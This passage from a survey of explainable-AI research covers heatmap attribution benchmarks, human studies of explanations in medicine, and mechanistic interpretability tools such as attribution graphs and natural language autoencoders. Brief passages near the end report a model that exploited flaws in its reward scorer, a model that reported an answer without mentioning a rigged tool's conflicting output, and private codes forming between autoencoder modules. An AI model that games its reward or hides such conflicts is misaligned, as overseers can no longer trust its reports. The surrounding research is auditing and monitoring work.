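| Pointing game, random pixel | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Mask, Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Mask, VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Mask, plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
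| Mask, random map | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A random pixel scores so well because the objects are large and usually central, and their boxes cover 59% of the picture on average. The plain gradient's 0.65 on the standard transformer is therefore barely better than chance, and Grad-CAM's 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2 is worse than chance. A high score also doesn't mean that most of the map's weight is on the object. On Swin-B, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was always in the box, but only 51% of the map's weight was on the object. None of the six methods put more than 60% of its weight on the object for any model.

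Nishankar and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT to linear attention, which mixes information from the whole image into every position of the final grid. The grid's activations are much flatter than Swin-B's, so the brightest cell does not show where the object is. VarGrad placed 57% of its weight on the object in the same model, which suggests that the model does respond to the object and that Grad-CAM fails to show it.

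The rankings of the methods by pointing-game score had an average correlation of only 0.35 between models, and just 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. A method that does well on a convolutional network therefore needs to be tested again on any other architecture. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image, about 500 times as long as SmoothGrad, but located objects slightly less well on average.

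The benchmark's models had between 9 and 88 million parameters, so it cannot separate the effects of design and size. It also used a single random seed and ignored the signs of the scores. The pointing-game scores may be less precise than 1,000 images would allow. For three of the models, all 33 scores are even hundredths, such as 0.84 and 0.86. That would almost never happen with 1,000 images but would always happen with 50. With 50 images, the margin of error would be around 0.1. The drop from 0.98 to 0.55 is much larger than that, but many of the smaller differences are not.

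The benchmark also included faithfulness correlation, which did not distinguish between any of the methods. Each trial changed 224 values, less than half a percent of the image, which may have been too few to affect the output measurably.

### How agreement can penalise an honest map

Both localisation tests, like the CLEVR-XAI masks, give a heatmap a higher score for being bright over the object, whether or not the model used the object. Suppose a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful heatmap might put 95% of its weight on the snow and 5% on the animal, for a mask score of 0.05. A program that outlines the animal without using the classifier could score 0.95. Choosing the higher-scoring map would therefore hide the classifier's reliance on snow.

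Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that comparing explanations with annotations makes sense only if the classifier relies on the same features as people, which it often does not. The benchmark's mask results are ambiguous for the same reason, because the weight outside the object may be noise or may reflect the model's use of the background.

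Eye-tracking data has the same limitation. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared heatmaps with records of where people looked in chest x-rays, photographs of birds and pictures of faces. It treats gaze as the ground truth, but gaze shows where people look, which may have little to do with the model. The study also used different attribution methods for different types of network, so differences in how well the heatmaps match gaze may come from the method rather than the network.

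Measures of agreement between heatmaps and human gaze conflicted. For Mamba models, some heatmaps overlapped almost completely with people's gaze but had almost no correlation with it. This can happen when both maps are nearly uniform. For example, if gaze is spread over four regions as 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%, and the heatmap's weight as 25%, 26%, 24% and 25%, the two maps overlap by 98% but have a correlation of 0.

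Methods can also rank differently on agreement with human annotations and on faithfulness. Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) summarises a *Diagnostics* study that compared four methods on images of lymph-node tissue. A variant of Grad-CAM agreed best with pathologists' annotations, while SHAP did best on a removal test. Overlap with annotations measures plausibility, so it is a poor way to choose a method for debugging. Overlap matters more when the reader has to find something in the image, such as a small bleed on a brain scan.

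### Predicting the model's output

Researchers test whether an explanation is useful by giving people a task, such as predicting what the model will do, spotting its errors, or making a decision with its help.

In an early and much-cited study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with LIME explanations.

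| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some of the change may come from extra time to think, though this is unlikely to account for all of it.

In another of their experiments, people compared explanations from the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" with explanations from a version trained on cleaned data. They usually picked the second, which was less accurate on the original test data but more accurate on new web pages (69.0% against 57.3%).

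Colin and colleagues used the wolf and husky task again, with better controls, as part of a study of 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images along with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some people saw no explanations and others saw heatmaps from one of six methods. A control group saw heatmaps of the most eye-catching parts of the image, computed without the network.

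This is a test of simulatability, like the task in which people predict a unit's activation from its visualisation. People saw the heatmaps only during the study phase, so the heatmaps could not help by revealing the answer. Half of the network's answers for the animals were wrong, so people could not succeed just by recognising the animal.

The usefulness score is a group's accuracy divided by that of the group with no explanations. For wolves and huskies, the Grad-CAM group averaged 82.5% and the group with no explanations 61.6%, which gives a score of 1.34.

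| Heatmap | Wolves and huskies | Two families of leaf | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, computed without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the snow shortcut. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where to look but not what to look for. If a map marks the ears of both foxes, the user still doesn't know which ear shape the network associates with each species. In line with this, heatmaps were less useful when the regions they marked looked alike in the two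 classes. But there were only three tasks, and other differences between them could also explain the pattern.

Scores on a deletion test did not predict which methods would help. If anything, the methods that scored as more faithful were less useful. Deletion scores are an unreliable measure of faithfulness, and the comparison covers only six methods, so these results do not show that faithfulness is unimportant.

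### Spotting errors and accepting advice

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to judge whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation. The researchers deliberately included many errors, some caused by imperceptible changes to the photograph.

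| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap from a separate object finder | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images with the predicted label | 76.1% | 57.2% |

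Similar images worked best on ImageNet, where they often made it obvious that the label was wrong. For dog breeds, people did significantly worse with similar images or extremal perturbation than with no explanation. Most lay people cannot tell a Gordon setter from a similar breed, even when shown examples.

Heatmaps looked better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest to match how often the network is right in practice. On ImageNet, people with heatmaps then beat the network alone by 6 to 8 points, while people with only the confidence score beat it by 4. But the object finder's heatmaps, which contain no information about the classifier, produced a gain in the same range, so the improvement may have come just from people looking more carefully at the object.

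The same study compared localisation scores with how often people judged an image correctly. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations for the three localisation measures were between 0.15 and 0.22, with 0.21 for the pointing game. All other correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. A good pointing-game score is therefore almost no evidence that a heatmap will help people judge a label.

*HIVE* (2021) tested Grad-CAM and three models with built-in explanations on nearly 1,000 people. Explanations made people trust even wrong predictions and did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and that it showed participants stored image parts sorted by class and without their activation values, which is not how part-prototype models use them.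 The second objection does not affect the Grad-CAM results.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied people doing text tasks with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

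Explanations can raise accuracy by making people accept more of an AI's advice, without helping them tell correct advice from wrong advice. In an invented example, people doing a yes-or-no task accept 70% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice, and explanations raise both figures by 10 points. If the AI is right 80% of the time, accuracy rises from 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 68% to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74%. If the AI is right half the time, accuracy is 65% with or without explanations. According to Bansal and colleagues, earlier studies had found that explanations helped only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team, which is when accepting more advice raises accuracy.

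### Reader studies in medicine

In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same images with and without help. One of the largest on explanations, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2026, also included the public. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 of them. This is how their accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they saw its advice:

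| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. It gave the highest overall accuracy because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right half the time and these effects had stayed the same, text would have lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and the bare prediction would have lowered it by 3.0.

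GPT-4V, a language model, wrote the explanations without access to the computation of the network that made the predictions. When the network mistook an odd-looking but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V could describe the mole in terms of the standard signs of cancer.

Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs, a much harder task. The AI's advice raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice did little harm, partly because the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without help, so there were few correct answers for it to change. Medical students followed the AI more on the same task, which is better evidence that experience protects people from wrong advice.

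In the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. They gained 8.1 points less with text, but the difference was not statistically significant. The share of physicians who simply followed the AI was 19 points higher when they saw its advice with text before making their own diagnosis rather than after.

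In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 brain CT scans. Each person read every scan without AI, with an AI prediction, and with both a prediction and visual annotations, in separate sessions and random order. Rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. Annotations made people less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans with a bleed.

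*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. It reports that the AI's advice was wrong in 20% of cases, and that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. That would raise an accuracy of 70% to about 81%. This increase combines the effects of the advice and the annotations, so it does not show how much the annotations added.

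Novak (2026) tested a commercial tool that marks abnormalities on head scans. Thirty clinicians detected 89.7% of critical abnormalities with the tool and 82.8% without it, but they correctly cleared 78.9% of normal scans with it and 84.5% without it. They all read the scans unaided first, then with the tool at least two weeks later. Nobody used the tool without its markings, so the study cannot separate the effect of these explanations from that of the rest of the tool.

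The brain-scan and skin results may differ because the brain-scan explanations are easier for their users to check. A physician can look at the marked spot and see whether there is blood, while a lay person cannot judge whether a mole's border is irregular enough to matter. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues that fits this account. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when they were simpler to follow than the task, but not when they were equally complex.

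### What a sound study needs

Most of the weaknesses above come from a missing comparison. A study that can show whether an explanation helps people needs at least these:

- A group that gets the same prediction without an explanation. Otherwise the benefit of the advice looks like a benefit of the explanation. The group should see the same confidence score too, because confidence changes behaviour on its own. In a study of 28 health professionals by Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, high scores increased trust and lowered diagnostic accuracy.
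- A group that gets uninformative explanations, such as the object finder's heatmaps. If these help as much as the real ones, people are not learning anything about the model.
- Enough cases where the model is wrong, with separate results for right and wrong advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a study that included ten cases with false AI findings and did not tell its nine readers how the cases had been chosen.

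The order of conditions can also affect the results. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which 116 clinicians diagnosed the same skin lesions first without AI, then with AI, then with AI and explanations. Any improvement in the last round could come from seeing the lesions for the third time. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning each person to one condition, as Colin and colleagues did, or by randomising the order.

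Small studies can also miss real effects or produce false ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested each explanation with about 30 people, and individual accuracy on ImageNet typically differed from the average by about 8 points. With groups of that size, a difference of less than about 4 points between two explanations could easily be due to chance. Only the similar images raised accuracy by close to 4 points over showing no explanation.

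Finally, researchers should measure how users behave, since users' opinions can be misleading. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that people standing in for patients were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, than physicians were. Satisfaction ratings can help designers make a product people like, but a hospital cannot use them to determine which explanations lead to better decisions.

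## From explaining inputs to explaining the inside of transformers

A heatmap shows which parts of the input mattered, but not what the model did with them. Researchers who study the inside of transformers try to find that out, and many of their tools are input attribution methods applied to internal components.

### Activation patching and its approximation

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. This is occlusion inside the network, with the copied activation as the filler. The component produces this value on ordinary text, but the value may not fit the other activations in the run.

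A language model should prefer "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". The logit for "are" minus the logit for "is" measures this preference. In an invented example, the difference is 4 after "The parents", and one neuron's activation is 3 there but 1 after "The parent". If replacing the 3 with 1 lowers the difference from 4 to 2.8, the neuron's effect is 1.2.

Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, has about 459,000 neurons at each token position, and patching them one by one would take a separate run for each. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass:

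estimated effect = (activation on prompt A − activation on prompt B) × gradient of the output

This is gradient times input, with the activation on the other prompt as the baseline. If the gradient for this neuron is 0.6, the estimate is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is exactly right.

The estimate is wrong when the output does not change linearly with the activation. Suppose a second neuron has the same two activations, but later layers use only the part of its activation a above 2, so it contributes ReLU(a − 2). Its contribution is 1 after "The parents" and 0 after "The parent".

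| Prompt used for the gradient | Gradient | Estimated effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The parents" (activation 3) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| "The parent" (activation 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher can use the estimates to choose components and then patch them properly. This corrects overestimates, but the researcher would never choose a component with an estimate of 0.

Like occlusion, activation patching can miss evidence that appears more than once. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If patching one neuron has little effect, the neuron may still be one of several that do the same job.

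### Finding circuits with older attribution methods

Integrated Gradients corrects the error in the table by averaging the gradient between the two activations. For the second neuron, the gradient is 0 between activations of 1 and 2, and 1 between activations of 2 and 3, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in activation, 2, gives the actual effect of 1. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this kind of averaging to score the connections between components.

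RelP, another method for finding circuits, borrows from relevance propagation. It treats some quantities as constants during the backward pass, including attention weights and the scaling factor in normalisation steps. It also holds σ(x) constant in SiLU(x) = x × σ(x), a non-linear function used in many models, where σ(x) is between 0 and 1. At x = 2, SiLU is 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18 because σ changes with x. RelP fixes σ at 0.88, so the score is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. Where two quantities are multiplied, RelP halves the gradient, as AttnLRP does.

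Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used both approaches to find the neurons behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentence openings for each of four sentence patterns, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. The two tests closely resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

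- Faithfulness. Set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and measure how much of the preference for the right verb remains. The ideal is 1.
- Completeness. Set the neurons in the circuit to their averages instead. The ideal is 0. (This is unrelated to the completeness axiom of Integrated Gradients.)

If the logit difference is 4 in the full model and 0 with every neuron set to its average, a circuit that preserves a difference of 3.8 has a faithfulness of 0.95. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, and Arora and colleagues estimated that roughly 100 were needed to control the behaviour. RelP did better than Integrated Gradients in almost every setting and used one backward pass instead of ten.

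Earlier studies had found neurons much less efficient than sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to where those studies measured activations. Each layer's small network applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, then mixes the results. Measuring activations before the mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller than measuring them afterwards. When the researchers also used RelP, neurons were as efficient as autoencoder features.

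The result concerns a choice between two verb forms in template sentences, and the count excludes attention. The result is therefore compatible with the much larger neuron counts per token that inneratom-ai reported. Because RelP holds attention weights constant, its scores cannot show why the model attended to "parents" instead of another word.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers also use gradients to find out which concepts a layer represents, as with the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, with one entry for each pair of an internal value and an output. The lens averages these tables over many token positions, and researchers use the average to convert a layer's activation into a ranked list of tokens. For example, "Texas" might be high on the list even if the model never writes it.

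Like SmoothGrad, the lens averages gradients because individual gradients are unreliable, but a few extreme values can distort the average. Suppose the gradient linking one activation to "Texas" is 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and −5 at four positions. The average is −0.5, so if the activation is 2, "Texas" gets a score of −1. Without the last position, the average would be 1 and the score would be 2.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two improved versions. The R-lens computes the gradients with relevance propagation. The J++ lens does this too, but groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the noisy groups. In their tests, the J++ lens was more reliable than the other two at revealing intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They present these results as preliminary.

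### Tracing one prompt through a model

Sparse autoencoders offer a different way to read an activation, by rewriting it as a sum:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a learned direction that represents a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features on any one input. At the word "Dallas", the sum might be 5 × "Dallas" + 3 × "Texas" plus a small error. Training rewards accurate sums with few active features, but Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that it does not reward readable features. Someone has to name the features afterwards, and the tests on random networks showed that a good name proves little.

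An attribution graph shows how features lead to an answer. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin or worked out the state first. A heatmap over the word "Dallas" would look the same in both cases.

To tell them apart, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and approximates what the model's layers compute. They then calculated each feature's contribution to later features and to the answer. In an invented example, if the "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and the gradient of the "Austin" logit with respect to it is 0.5, the connection between them has a strength of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. In the real graph, a "Texas" feature became active before the model produced "Austin".

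The two-step account was still only a hypothesis, because the graph describes the imitation rather than the original model. To test it, the researchers replaced the "Texas" feature in the original model with a "California" one, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld treat this kind of test as the best available standard for an explanation, because it could have proved the hypothesis wrong.

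They also object that two different mechanisms can give the same outputs, so the transcoder's features may not match anything in the original model. Rudin made the same objection to the linear model of COMPAS. The California test reduces the problem, since the effect appeared in the original model's answer. In a version of Llama, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state, and changed the model's output by adjusting those neurons. This supports the two-step account without relying on a transcoder, though in a different model.

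Šekrst and Geld note that tracing the Dallas prompt took a lot of human work. Tracing any other prompt would too. Automatic feature attribution would be much quicker, but it would need to predict the effects of interventions.

### Testing SHAP on autoencoder features

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) tested whether SHAP scores reflect the causal effects of features inside a language model. Xie and Al-Moubayed used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained two classifiers to judge the sentiment of film reviews from those features, and used SHAP and other methods to score how much each feature contributed to the classifiers' output. Then they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its logit for "wonderful" minus its logit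 for "awful".

Importance is the rank correlation between the sizes of the scores and the sizes of the effects. Direction also takes the signs into account.

| Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, small neural network | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| The linear classifier's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |

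SHAP gave some idea of which features had large effects, but its correlations for the direction of effects were not statistically significant. The attribution methods agreed with one another much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 for the small neural network. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

The test disadvantages SHAP more than it appears to, because the SHAP scores explain the classifiers, while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2. A feature can help a classifier recognise a positive review without making GPT-2 more likely to write "wonderful".

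Averaging SHAP scores probably also affects their signs. For the linear classifier, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its activation and an average activation. These differences nearly cancel out over many sentences, so the sign of the mean score may be mostly chance. Scores for single sentences captured direction better, but their average correlation among active features was still only 0.14 for the linear classifier.

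Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. They measured how often the scores ranked a feature affected by the edit above an unaffected one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. This happened 79% of the time when they added a sentiment clause, but only 52% when they deleted a sentiment word.

### Translating activations into text

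Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, are the internal counterpart of free-text rationales. Instead of a list of features, they produce a short English description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two modified copies of the model under study:

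1. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word's vector and writes four or five short passages about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only that text and produces an activation ĥ.

Training minimises the average squared error, |h − ĥ|². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by trial and error, with higher rewards for texts that lead to better reconstructions. The finished systems explained 60–80% of the variance in activations. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always produced the average activation.

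The two modules can learn a private code, as Lei and colleagues' selector and predictor can, because the objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with this by first training both modules on summaries written by Claude, and by penalising the verbaliser for drifting from that style.

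The descriptions led to useful hypotheses. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 received an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. An attribution graph supported this hypothesis. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature outweighed an "ends in 92" feature.

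The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. When Claude was about to complete a couplet, the description mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model. When they added it at a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time.

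The mouse result might only mean that the edit promoted the word "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. Claude was asked for an odd number but told that even ones would be rewarded, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd answers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that Claude had a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output, would produce the same result. The result also appears not to replicate on the public version of the model.

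### Why a good reconstruction can come from false text

Šekrst and Geld's main argument is that a text can identify an activation without describing it. Suppose the verbaliser writes "a story about horses" whenever the input is about ships, and the reconstructor learns to turn that phrase into the activation for ships. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. As quoted in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), he took this mostly as a sign that the training cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

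*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an experiment from the research programme MATS, resembles the horse example. The researchers trained two autoencoders on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, starting one from honest summaries written by Claude and the other from deliberately false ones. A language model then checked the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions against the original text.

| Starting summaries | Variance explained | True claims before reconstruction training | True claims after |
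|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reconstruction was almost equally good, although the first autoencoder's summaries contained about eleven times as many true claims. Training for reconstruction also made the honest version less accurate. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the passage about that word contributes most to the reconstruction.

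The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate, though its reconstruction was worse, at 61%. Its claims about themes were true 64% of the time, compared with 28% for named things and 24% for details. Claims about the input are easier to check than claims about the model's reasoning, which can't be looked up.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions from another Qwen autoencoder. The reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of claims. This figure is a lower bound, because the test missed some information that the activations were known to contain. The reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depended on the general topic more than on specific facts.

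In a second experiment, which used small models and artificial text with known contents, the reconstructor often relied on private codes, false wording that worked only between the two modules. Dingeto detected these codes by passing the text to a separately trained reconstructor, much as a separately trained predictor can be used to check a selector's rationale. With the new reconstructor, the share of claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23% on the slots with codes, while true claims kept their effect.

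Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own systems, since paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. But descriptions without codes can still contain factual errors. They recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes, then confirming important findings by other methods.

The descriptions can help when used this way, despite their errors. In an auditing test, an AI agent had to find out why a model behaved oddly. The model had learned from invented documents about flaws in the system that scored its answers, and it was exploiting them. Agents with access to a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Describing a single activation takes about 500 tokens of generated text, which limits wider use.

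### A continuation or a different aim

Researchers disagree about whether this work is a new field or older explainability research under a new name. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how a separate "mechanistic" community developed alongside existing research on interpreting language models, and argue that the label is partly cultural.

There is a strong case that methods for explaining the inside of transformers continue those for explaining inputs, because attribution patching, RelP and the scores in attribution graphs all multiply an activation, or a change in one, by some form of gradient. Some evaluation mistakes have also recurred. Researchers compared heatmaps from trained and random networks in 2018, but they did not test sparse autoencoders on random transformers until 2025, when the method was already popular. Judging a natural language autoencoder by its reconstruction repeats a known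 problem with rationales, which can support accurate predictions without giving the real reason for them.

The opposing view is that the aim has changed. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, quotes a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues that compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Unlike an input attribution, the Dallas graph describes intermediate steps, and the researchers tested that description by replacing "Texas" with "California" in one step of the computation. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already used an intervention when they cut source tags out of horse pictures, but they changed the input.

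Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish two technical meanings of "mechanistic". The narrow one requires a causal claim, while the broad one covers any study of a model's internals. The Dallas result is mechanistic in the narrow sense. A sentence from a natural language autoencoder meets that standard only after someone has tested it by intervention. Studying a model's internals therefore does not by itself make an explanation more faithful than a heatmap.

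### The turn to practical uses

Two leading laboratories have since moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well and on which it has an advantage over other researchers.

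Anthropic described a similar change a year later. Its interpretability team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that recent models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. Another is that models have carried out unwanted actions, including cyber exploits against real systems, and investigators need to know what led to them. Tools that translate activations into text now support some of Anthropic's monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

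At the same time, some researchers have returned to studying single neurons, an approach that Cammarata defends in his essay. This doesn't require a second network to imitate the model, so nobody has to check how accurate the imitation is. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, used the Jacobian lens to study what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the John who gave his name to a Gospel. An automated description based on what activates the neuron did not mention "John".

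They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that these outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. When a fact depended on many neurons, those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a fact can be spread across neurons and still be interpretable.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) then compared neurons with trained tools on safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. In a study of "unlearning", which is meant to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from a model, most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead, and examining individual neurons helped to show how.

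## What public research programmes paid for and found

Public money paid for several of the methods described so far. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, ran a four-year programme called Explainable AI (XAI) from May 2017 to 2021. In June 2026, it announced another, AI Forge, with the US National Science Foundation (NSF). DARPA's decisions about what to build, who would use it and what would count as success changed considerably between the two programmes.

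### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA issued its call for proposals in August 2016. The explanations were meant for people who depend on an AI system's output. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha give the examples of an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from software and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission. An explanation was supposed to help such people understand a decision, learn the system's strengths and weaknesses, and predict how it would behave.

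In its August 2016 briefing for bidders, DARPA said it expected 8 to 12 development teams, each costing $800,000 to $2 million a year. It chose 11, plus one team to study the psychology of explanation. At those rates, the development teams would have cost $35–88 million over four years, but this estimate is based on the plan rather than spending records.

DARPA assumed that the most accurate kinds of model were also the hardest to explain. A chart in its call for proposals showed deep learning as accurate but hard to explain, and decision trees as the reverse. Rudin, writing while the programme was under way, objected that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She contrasted it with her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results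 helped more, because it led her team to correct problems in the data.

Gunning and Aha call the chart "notional", so DARPA was not presenting it as a measurement. But the assumed trade-off between accuracy and readability still shaped the agency's funding, which covered a range of options between the two. Some teams modified deep networks to learn more readable features or generate explanations. Others trained readable models, or fitted a simple model to a black box's behaviour, as LIME does.

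Several teams worked on images and language:

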